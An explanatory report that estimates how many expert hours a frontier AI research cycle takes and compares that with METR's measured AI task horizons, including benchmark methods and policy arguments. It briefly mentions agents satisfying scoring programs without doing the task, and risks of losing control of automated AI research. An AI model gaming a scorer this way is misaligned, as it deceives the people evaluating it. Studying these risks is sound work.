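# Comparing the length of a frontier AI research cycle with the growth of AI task horizons

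## The two quantities and why people compare them

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models largely by experiment. A researcher has an idea, tries it on a model, reads the result and decides what to do next. One pass through these steps is a research cycle, and the skilled working time it takes is the cycle length. Meanwhile, AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, most often half the time. Both quantities are measured in hours of human work, so people compare them and ask when the time horizon will reach the cycle length. The projected date is called the crossing date.

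### One research cycle, step by step

As an example of ordinary research, suppose a team suspects that its language model is poor at multi-step arithmetic because its training data contains few worked solutions. The team hypothesizes that replacing a little of the web text in that data with worked solutions would improve the model's arithmetic without making it worse at anything else.

Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide that this idea deserves computer time more than the others on the list. The team then designs the experiment. Training a full-size model to test the idea would cost far too much, so the team plans several small models that differ only in their data. One gets the old mixture, and the others get different shares of worked solutions. The team also picks the tests for scoring the models, and a careful team writes down beforehand how large a gain would count as success.

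Next the team gathers the worked solutions, removes duplicates and checks that no test questions have slipped into the training text, since having seen the answers would inflate the model's score. Someone writes or adapts the code that mixes the data and launches the training jobs. During training, a machine may fail overnight or the model's error may suddenly jump, and a person has to decide whether to restart, go back to an earlier saved copy or let the run continue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large training runs as particularly tricky because it depends on rules of thumb and improvised fixes.

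Suppose the scores then show that the models trained on more worked solutions do slightly better at arithmetic and slightly worse at summarizing. The team has to check whether the gain is bigger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe, and whether the models learned arithmetic or only the format of the test. This may take another run. Eventually the team drops the idea, repeats the test on a larger model or puts the new mixture into the company's next main training run, and it tells colleagues what it found. That decision ends the cycle and usually leads to the next hypothesis.

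*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a general version of this sequence. It divides a frontier company's work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and splits those into more than sixty tasks. OpenAI now sorts its agents' work by the same phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop, which is why a whole cycle is a harder test than its parts. For example, an AI that writes flawless training code but mistakes noise for an improvement has not completed the experiment.

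Cycle length counts only the work. If the small models train for four days while a researcher looks in for an hour, the hour counts and the four days do not. (How many hours a typical cycle adds up to is a harder question, partly because it is unclear how much of the thinking behind the hypothesis belongs to it.)

### What a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the output, edit files and try again until it finishes or runs out of budget. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The most relevant benchmark here comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check.

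It is hard to know from a benchmark score, such as a 60% pass rate on a set of tasks, what an AI agent could do in a job. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed translating such scores into human time. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and their working time on each one, measured or sometimes estimated, becomes its baseline time. Agents then attempt the same tasks. They tend to pass the short ones and fail the long ones, and a fitted curve gives the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success falls to a chosen level. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter for the same agent, because the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark performance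 intuitive in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also credits the measure with putting AI capabilities into interpretable units, but revises how METR computes them.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same is true of research work, an agent whose horizon equals the cycle length would complete some kinds of experiment almost always and other kinds almost never.

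Doubling time is how long the best available time horizon takes to double. If it stays constant, the horizon grows exponentially, so going from one week to two takes as long as going from one hour to two. For example, a hypothetical one-hour horizon that doubled every year would reach eight hours after three years and 64 hours after six. This is why a benchmark of fairly short tasks seems relevant to whole projects. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, observes that AI has not automated knowledge work widely because most valuable work is ill-defined, depends on a lot of context and takes days or weeks. He thinks the growth in time horizons suggests that this is about to change.

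### Difficulty, not running time

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is, based on how long it takes a skilled person. The most common misreading is that they measure how long an agent can run by itself, which METR rejects in the first answer of its FAQ. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person ten hours in an hour or two, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run all weekend and produce nothing useful, which would not lengthen its horizon. Misreadings of METR's chart are common enough that the journalist Derek Thompson compiled a list of them, quoting METR's Sydney Von Arx on the many ways people are "reading too much into the graph."

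Given this correction, the quantity to compare with a time horizon is the human work an experiment involves, not the number of days between the idea and the result or the time an agent would take to do the experiment.

In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of *serial* human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labor is work in which each step depends on the ones before. A thousand separate one-hour math problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

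A research cycle mostly fits that description. In the arithmetic example, whoever interprets the scores needs to know how the team filtered the data and what went wrong during training. But some of the work can be done in parallel. One person can write the tests while another collects the worked solutions, and several people can share the job of looking after the training runs. The total labor in a cycle therefore probably somewhat overstates its length as a task in METR's sense.

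### Why a completed cycle would be a warning sign

AI companies already describe their goals in terms of human working time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a human-directed system that can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an expert a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As long as people do this in every cycle, their working hours limit how many cycles the company can complete, and someone sees each result before the next step.

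An agent that completed whole cycles unaided would remove the limit, and also the check unless the company deliberately kept it. The company could run as many copies as its computers allowed, day and night. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that might follow, in which AI systems find improvements that produce more capable AI systems, which find further improvements. They say oversight could get better or worse. Researchers freed from routine work might spend more time on checking, with AI tools to help them. But fewer people might have the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, while the volume of code and decisions to review grew. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists dangers that governments in particular would have to deal with. New means of cyber or biological attack might arrive before defenses against them, companies might lose control of their models,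 and power might become concentrated in one company whose internal systems were far more capable than anything the public could use.

Researchers disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues say the evidence for a feedback loop is limited, and that a shortage of computing power could weaken it. IFP thinks even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. But Epoch AI points out that a dramatic acceleration could start well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers a great deal.

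A completed research cycle is therefore an imperfect warning sign. An agent that completes one modest data experiment has not replaced a laboratory, and a company's research might accelerate sharply while people are still involved in every experiment. The advantage of using a completed cycle is that a government could define it in advance and check whether it had happened. Others already use similar markers. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates when laboratories will reach "fully unsteered experiment loops". Google DeepMind has thresholds for both the automation and the acceleration of machine-learning research, and says its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither.

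### Why want a date beforehand

A government could wait for the event before acting, but Chan and colleagues note that working out a new technology's effects and developing a response already takes years. IFP favors conditional rules, under which a government would specify now which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, set thresholds, and give any company that passes one incentives to move people and computers to safer uses. Such rules first require methods for measuring whether a company has passed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed, found that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies were the least developed parts, and that most of what the regime would need to function did not yet exist.

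Exponential growth makes waiting riskier. One doubling time before the crossing date, the time horizon is still only half of what a full cycle requires, and an observer could easily conclude that there was plenty of time left. IFP asks how long policymakers have to decide if progress stays exponential. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

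Looking inside the companies would be the most direct way to see automation coming, and METR has recommended that the US government measure how far the leading developers have automated their research. Outsiders can't easily do this. METR had unusually high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help competitors.

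That leaves public trends, and the time horizon is one of the few measured in the same units as a researcher's working day. Epoch AI acknowledges that forecasters using this method extrapolate what is easy to measure, and that benchmark tasks miss much of what makes research hard. For example, adjusting a small, old language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

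A projected crossing date needs four inputs:

- The cycle length, in hours of skilled work. Experiments differ, so this will be a range.
- The current time horizon, at a stated success rate. METR's latest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure."
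- The growth rate of the horizon, normally as a doubling time, along with some reason to think it will hold.
- A conversion factor, meaning the number of hours of benchmark horizon that correspond to one hour of horizon on real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can accomplish. If so, the factor is well above one.

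The target horizon is the cycle length multiplied by the conversion factor. The estimated wait is the number of doublings from the current horizon to that target, multiplied by the doubling time. A factor-of-two error in the cycle length, the current horizon or the conversion factor moves the estimated date by one doubling time, whereas the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait.

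## How much expert work a research cycle takes

There is very little published data on how many hours of skilled work an AI experiment takes. One can still estimate the cycle length by listing the tasks involved, giving each a range of hours, and adding up the ranges. A few studies have timed experts on similar work, which allows a rough check.

The hours depend heavily on the kind of experiment. Take the team that suspects more worked solutions in the training data would improve its model's arithmetic. Its work could involve three quite different research cycles:

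- A small-scale test tries a method that is new to the team on small models. Training several small models on different data mixtures for the first time is an example.
- A variation changes one thing in an experiment that already works. Someone might repeat the test with half as many worked solutions.
- A main-run improvement starts from a promising small-scale result and carries it into the training of the company's next flagship model.

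The hours for a main-run improvement exclude the small-scale test that comes before it, so taking an idea to the flagship model requires the hours for both stages.

### An estimate for each phase

Epoch AI's six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) make a convenient checklist because each has its own inputs and outputs. The run phase, for instance, might begin with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with final results. Epoch AI compiled the tasks in each phase from earlier literature and brainstorming, and split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It rates how far AI has automated each task but doesn't estimate how many hours each takes.

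OpenAI's use of the taxonomy does not fill this gap. In September 2026 OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a minimal share. But tokens are a poor guide to human hours, because a data pipeline takes a lot of text to write, while a decision to drop a project might take only one line in a chat after a week of thought.

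The hours in the following table are rough estimates based on the tasks involved, not published figures. They are for researchers who know the company's code and have ordinary software tools but no AI agents.

| Phase | Variation (hours) | Small-scale test (hours) | Main-run improvement (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 0.5–2 | 3–15 | 10–80 |
| Design | 0.5–3 | 8–40 | 30–170 |
| Build | 1–8 | 20–120 | 120–800 |
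| Run | 0.5–4 | 4–40 | 40–300 |
| Analyze | 1–6 | 10–60 | 80–500 |
| Communicate | 0.5–2 | 5–25 | 20–150 |
| Total | 4–25 | 50–300 | 300–2,000 |

These ranges are so wide that an ordinary average would mostly reflect the upper end. The geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is a better middle value. It is about 10 hours (a quarter of a 40-hour week) for a variation, 120 hours (three weeks) for a small-scale test and 775 hours (19 weeks) for a main-run improvement.

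Most of the expert work in a variation is making sure that only the intended thing has changed, then reading the results. This work might take as much as 25 hours if the change required filtering the data again.

Building a small-scale test takes between half a week and three weeks because it needs new code and often new data. In the arithmetic example, much of that time would go into preparing the worked solutions. Analysis takes the next largest share of the work. After a surprising score, researchers usually have to read individual answers and perhaps train another model or two to rule out an accident.

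The main-run figures are much larger because more steps have to succeed. According to OpenAI, researchers design the improvement, write evaluations for it, write infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A method that helps small models can fail on large ones, so the team would probably repeat the test at several sizes. It would also have to check that the new data mixture works with the other changes planned for the same model, and convince whoever controls the run to accept the mixture.

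Epoch AI's taxonomy divides the run phase into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the company's public services reliable. The table counts only monitoring, because only that clearly belongs to a particular experiment. The hardware needs maintenance whichever experiments are running on it. Counting only monitoring understates the company's total labor for an experiment. But an agent doing the experiment would use the same computers, maintained by the same people, so the narrower count is the right one to compare with a time horizon.

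The low total assumes that every phase goes smoothly, and the high total assumes that every phase goes badly. The lengths of the phases are somewhat related, since a complicated method takes longer both to build and to interpret, but most cycles probably fall well between the two totals.

The split between phases is also uncertain, but some outside evidence roughly fits it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training). On that division, building and running are engineering, and they make up about half of the hours in a small-scale test. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, reports that some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to solve the evaluations discussed in the interviews might have automated half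 of their working hours. Two of the researchers objected that real research relies on more open-ended tasks than those evaluations contained, which suggests that the automatable half was mainly well-defined work. The interviews are weak support because they reflect a few people's descriptions of how they worked before agents were common.

The high end of each total is about six times the low end, a difference of just over two and a half doublings of the time horizon. The middle of the range for a main-run improvement is more than six doublings above the middle of the range for a variation. A projected crossing date therefore means little unless readers know which kind of cycle it refers to.

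### Working time and calendar time

Suppose a training run takes three weeks, or 504 hours of machine time. A researcher who checks the graphs for ten minutes twice a day spends seven hours on it. If the run crashes once and the researcher spends an afternoon restarting it, the run adds about eleven hours of expert work to the cycle.

A flagship training run is expensive enough that a company would want someone monitoring it at all hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for three weeks would take 504 hours of work. But a flagship run usually combines many improvements, so those hours should be divided among them. If the run combined thirty, each one's share would be about 17 hours.

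Calendar time can also be shorter than working time. Ten people working full-time on an improvement for a month put in about 1,600 hours. So when a researcher says an experiment "took a month", the work might have been anything from a few dozen hours alongside other projects to most of a person-year.

Expert work and calendar time also respond differently to automation. Suppose a small-scale test takes 120 hours of work and three weeks of training, which one person does in sequence over six weeks. An agent that did all the work instantly would still have to wait three weeks for the training, so the cycle would be only twice as fast. A company could use the freed hours to run more experiments at once, if it had enough computers, but OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. A time horizon equal to the cycle length would therefore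 show that an agent can do the work of an experiment, though the experiment's calendar time might barely change.

### Experts against the clock

METR's benchmark RE-Bench provides some of the best-known timings of people doing AI research. In it, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, for a total of 568 hours of work. Kwa and colleagues included RE-Bench in the human-timed tasks they used to compute time horizons.

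METR set the eight-hour limit, so it isn't a measure of how long a piece of AI research takes. The scores show how far an expert gets in that time, but not how long the expert would need to finish. Since the tasks are open-ended, they may have no natural stopping point.

Each RE-Bench task also covers only part of a research cycle, mostly building and running experiments, with some design and analysis. Most of the tasks come with a scoring function, a program that measures how good the current solution is, so an expert can try something, see whether the score goes up and try something else. The arithmetic team starts without such a program and has to choose the tests, decide how large a gain would matter and find out whether the gain is real. RE-Bench participants were also given their question, and nobody had to decide afterwards whether the result belonged in a flagship model.

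A variation is the closest match, because its question and measurements also already exist. The eight-hour time limit is near the middle of the estimated range for a variation, although a limit can't really confirm an estimate.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks of AI research report no human baseline, or only the score people reached after eight or 40 hours. The benchmarks' problems often do not reflect frontier work either. METR thinks agents could plausibly do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods frontier companies use.

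OpenAI's benchmark *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses longer tasks. Each task is to reproduce the experiments in one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without looking at the original code. This means understanding the paper, writing the software, running the experiments and fixing whatever goes wrong. Starace and colleagues estimated that a replication takes an expert at least several days.

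Eight people who had, or were working toward, a PhD in machine learning provided the human baseline. They took on the papers they felt most confident about replicating, and each of four papers got three independent attempts. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants worked part-time within a four-week window, each with a single graphics processor, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

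The researchers scored each attempt against a detailed checklist that they had written with one of the paper's original authors. On the three papers for which they had a full record, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers. The model was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Human scores climbed slowly in the early hours, perhaps because participants were still digesting the paper. (Agents have improved a great deal since. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports a score of 61% for its own system on one of the 20 papers.)

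If 48 hours buys 41.4% of the points, a full replication at the same rate would take 116 hours. That is very close to the middle estimate of 120 hours for a small-scale test, but there are several reasons not to make much of the agreement:

- The checklist weights each item by its importance, so the remaining 58.6% of the points could take far more work, or less.
- The timesheets counted hours when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. The true working time was therefore shorter than 48 hours, by an unknown amount.
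- Keeping only the best attempt, and letting participants choose familiar papers, makes the experts look faster than a typical researcher would be.
- Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to earn a perfect score, so "a full replication" is partly an imaginary target.

A replication also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a research cycle and repeats other parts several times. The participants did not have to think of the idea or work out which experiments would test it, and they could see from the paper what the results should look like. But a paper often reports many experiments. One paper's checklist had 94 entries and another's had 2,551. The comparison suggests that tens to a few hundred hours is a sensible range for a small-scale test, but it can't narrow the range much further.

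PaperBench also offers a clue about how long analysis takes, since an expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication by hand. The average checklist has 416 requirements, and the researchers aimed to make each one checkable in under 15 minutes, which would put the total at 104 hours at most. Grading is not the same as interpreting a new result, and a whole paper covers more than one experiment, but the grading time shows that checking whether experiments worked can take a substantial fraction of the time needed to do them. Estimates that allow only an afternoon for analysis are therefore probably too low.

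### What surveys and companies report

Neither benchmark measures how long researchers at a frontier company spend on their own experiments. No such company appears to have published a time study of experiments from hypothesis to conclusion.

The closest measure would be data on how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this, and suggest that outside organizations could help by building time-tracking software. They expect tracking time to take more effort than counting staff or adding up computer use. OpenAI's November 2026 update included a section on how its researchers allocate their time. But percentages of a working week don't show how long an experiment takes, since a researcher who spends 40% of the week writing code could be finishing one experiment a month or five.

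Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. METR asked them how they divide their working time between activities, but its published analysis did not cover the answers. METR would like to see a similar survey inside the major AI companies, but people are bad at answering this question. By far the most common sign of poor data in METR's survey was that a respondent's activities added up to at least 150% of their working time. To measure the cycle length reliably, a company would probably need timesheets or software logs.

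Some companies already collect data from which they could estimate how much expert work a research cycle takes. OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Dividing working hours by experiments would give a rough average of the hours spent on each. For example, someone who works 160 hours a month and completes eight experiments spends an average of at most 20 hours on each. But if the company counts every training run as an experiment, a single small-scale test might count as a dozen, and the average would be far too low. OpenAI also points out that its computing power has grown since 2025, which by itself lets people launch more runs.

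Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by human working time, so Anthropic must have some estimate of the hours. The index relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own model, Claude. It also measures tasks, so Anthropic would need to know which tasks belonged to the same experiment to get a cycle length. OpenAI likewise estimates how long the tasks it delegates to agents would take a person, but the figures The Rundown AI reports are for tasks of two to eight hours, which is shorter than even a modest small-scale test.

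Publishing an average cycle length seems unlikely to help competitors much, though publishing the details of particular experiments could. Among the data still missing for estimating a crossing date, the average might be one of the easiest for a government to request.

### Why the range is so wide

#### Team size

The cycle length is the sum of everyone's hours, so meetings add to it quickly. If eight people meet for half an hour every week, they use 40 hours in ten weeks. Larger teams also spend more time explaining things to each other, which is part of why communication takes up to 150 hours in the main-run estimate.

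Epoch AI suggests that agents may never have to write a memo of key takeaways if they can share information in other ways, but dropping the whole communication phase would shorten a small-scale test by at most 10%. Totals for large teams need a bigger correction, because much of their work happens in parallel, while METR's time horizon is about serial work. If ten people worked on an improvement side by side, the serial part could be a small fraction of 2,000 hours. The main-run total is therefore the most likely to overstate the task length that an agent would face.

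#### Existing tools

A variation takes four hours only if the company already has software that launches the training runs, records the results and compares them with earlier ones. Without that software, it could take as long as a small-scale test. This is one reason to doubt that timings from universities apply to frontier companies, which have better tools but also far larger and more complicated code.

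AI tools make these hours harder to estimate. The median respondent in METR's survey said that AI made their work three times as fast. Taken literally, this would cut a small-scale test from 50–300 hours to about 17–100. The true effect is probably smaller. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the effect of AI on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. People also use AI to do extra work that they wouldn't have done by hand, such as building a polished interactive dashboard. But some of the time savings look real. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments reported declining attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

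The estimates in the table assume that researchers work without agents. If the cycle length meant the hours people spend with today's AI tools, it would shrink every time the tools improved, and the time horizon would seem to catch up partly because agents had already taken over some of the cycle. But fewer and fewer researchers work without agents, so the assumption will get harder to check.

#### Failed attempts

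Crashed runs and bugs are part of a cycle, and the upper ends of the ranges allow for them. An experiment that shows an idea doesn't work also completes a cycle, since the team has reached a conclusion it can act on.

Each successful idea takes much more work than a single cycle. If one small-scale test in five produced something worth keeping, a company would spend about 600 hours on tests for every idea that went forward, before any main-run work. Published papers leave out most of this work because they describe the version that worked, so PaperBench participants never had to go through the original researchers' failed attempts. The single cycle is the right unit for the crossing date, because an agent that can complete one can presumably be asked to complete another. A forecast of how fast the company's models would improve should instead use the total work per successful idea.

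#### Choosing the question

The estimate of 3 to 15 hours for deciding in a small-scale test covers reading, discussing the idea and comparing it with the alternatives. It leaves out time spent on ideas the team rejected. Suppose five people spend an hour discussing each of twenty ideas and then test four. They have used 100 hours, or 25 hours per test, which is more than the top of the range. If we also counted the years in which the researchers learned to tell good ideas from bad ones, no cycle would have a sensible length. Time horizons also leave out an expert's training and count only the time the expert spends on the task.

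On the narrower count, deciding makes up about 5% of the hours in a small-scale test, so including it hardly changes the estimate. It matters much more for what an agent has to be able to do, because an agent that could do everything except decide would still need a person to start every cycle. Epoch AI made its taxonomy more detailed around tasks that need "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe, because people seem to disagree about them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with one worth testing.

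## How a time horizon is measured, and where it stands

The middle estimates for a research cycle range from about 10 hours of expert work for a variation to 775 hours for a main-run improvement. METR's latest figure for the best public AI models is a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. That figure depends on several measurement choices, some of which can change it by a factor of two.

### Tasks and baseline times

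METR's original task set, published in March 2025, combines three collections. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the retitled version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, lists 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench tasks. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

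METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions as the agents. The baseline time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if three people finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, it is 8 hours. If a fourth person gives up after 10 hours, that attempt doesn't count. Excluding failures matters because only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original set succeeded.

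When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes after consulting an expert. All RE-Bench tasks get a baseline time of eight hours because that was the time limit.

The people METR hires also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and thinks they probably take longer than an expert already working on the project would.

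### Repeated runs

METR now has each agent attempt each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time, for a total of roughly a thousand runs per agent. The original study used about eight runs per task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, and METR rescores those where necessary. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

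When a task has a continuous score, METR converts it to a pass or fail by comparing it with human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, as GPT-5 did, so repeating a task adds little information. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, found that an agent's runs on a given task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, a curve like METR's would predict about 60%. A precise time horizon therefore depends more on testing many different tasks than on running each one many times.

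### The curve and a worked example

METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the baseline time. If $t$ is a task's baseline time and $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of completing it, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit determines two numbers for each agent. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, since setting $t = h$ gives $p = 1/2$. The second, $\beta$, is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon at any success rate:

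$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent passes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as task length rises by a factor of 16, so $\beta$ is 1. The 50% point is midway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, so $h$ is the square root of 2 × 32, or 8 hours.

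The curve also predicts success rates at other task lengths. The agent should pass 89% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 8 × (1/4) = 2 hours, as expected. On a 120-hour task, the middle estimate for a small-scale test, its predicted chance of success is 1 in 16, or about 6%. This prediction depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the longest task the agent attempted.

With real data no curve passes through every point, so METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs.

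The logistic curve is a convenient choice that no theory of how agents fail predicts. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of math and programming puzzles, also tried a curve based on exponential decay. Both curves produced horizons of similar magnitude and much the same ranking of models. The study treats its horizons in hours as a summary of results on one benchmark, which would change with different tasks or people.

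With only two adjustable numbers, the curve can also behave oddly. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a note on its modeling assumptions that used the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes but occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. The failures on short tasks had made the original curve unnaturally flat, which moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. For the same reason, as METR had pointed out in January, an agent that gets better at the tasks it rarely completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

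### From 170 tasks to the 16-hour ceiling

The original set had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people eight hours or more. As agents improved, METR needed more long tasks. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new set has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more.

The new set changed the time horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

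| Model | 50% horizon on the original set (minutes) | 50% horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, which made the growth since 2023 look about 20% faster. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the added tasks. It had also switched to new software for running the agents, but this made much less difference. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times in version 1.1.

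The improvement didn't last long, because stronger models soon passed most of the long tasks too. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of more than three and a half doublings. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

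The ceiling exists because an agent's 50% horizon is hard to locate without plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, and version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Two hypothetical agents with horizons of 20 and 40 hours, both with a slope of 1, would succeed on 30-hour tasks 40% and 57% of the time, respectively. If the set contained five such tasks, the expected difference would be less than one task, and chance could easily hide or reverse it, even though one agent is twice as good by METR's measure.

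In June, METR again reached the limit of what its tasks could measure when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It hoped to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities but couldn't (METR, 2026). The model completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

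### Twenty-seven hours or a working week

METR published results from a harder set of tasks on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgment. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days.

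Some press reports gave a longer figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a claim by The Information, a technology news outlet, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A standard 40-hour week is roughly one and a half times METR's figure.

The press claim gives no success rate, so the two statements are compatible if "can finish" means "sometimes finishes". With a slope of 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would pass about 40% of 40-hour tasks. The journalists may also have rounded up. Both accounts concern the same METR update, so the press claim is weak evidence for a separate, longer measurement. Estimating a crossing date requires a number with a stated success rate, so 27 hours at 50% is the better one to use.

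Naam gives a third estimate, 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026, based on converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style hours. This is close to METR's 27 hours, but METR's figure is for a 50% success rate and Naam's is apparently for 80%. An agent with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours and a slope of 1 would have a 50% horizon of 107 hours, so the two estimates disagree by about a factor of four.

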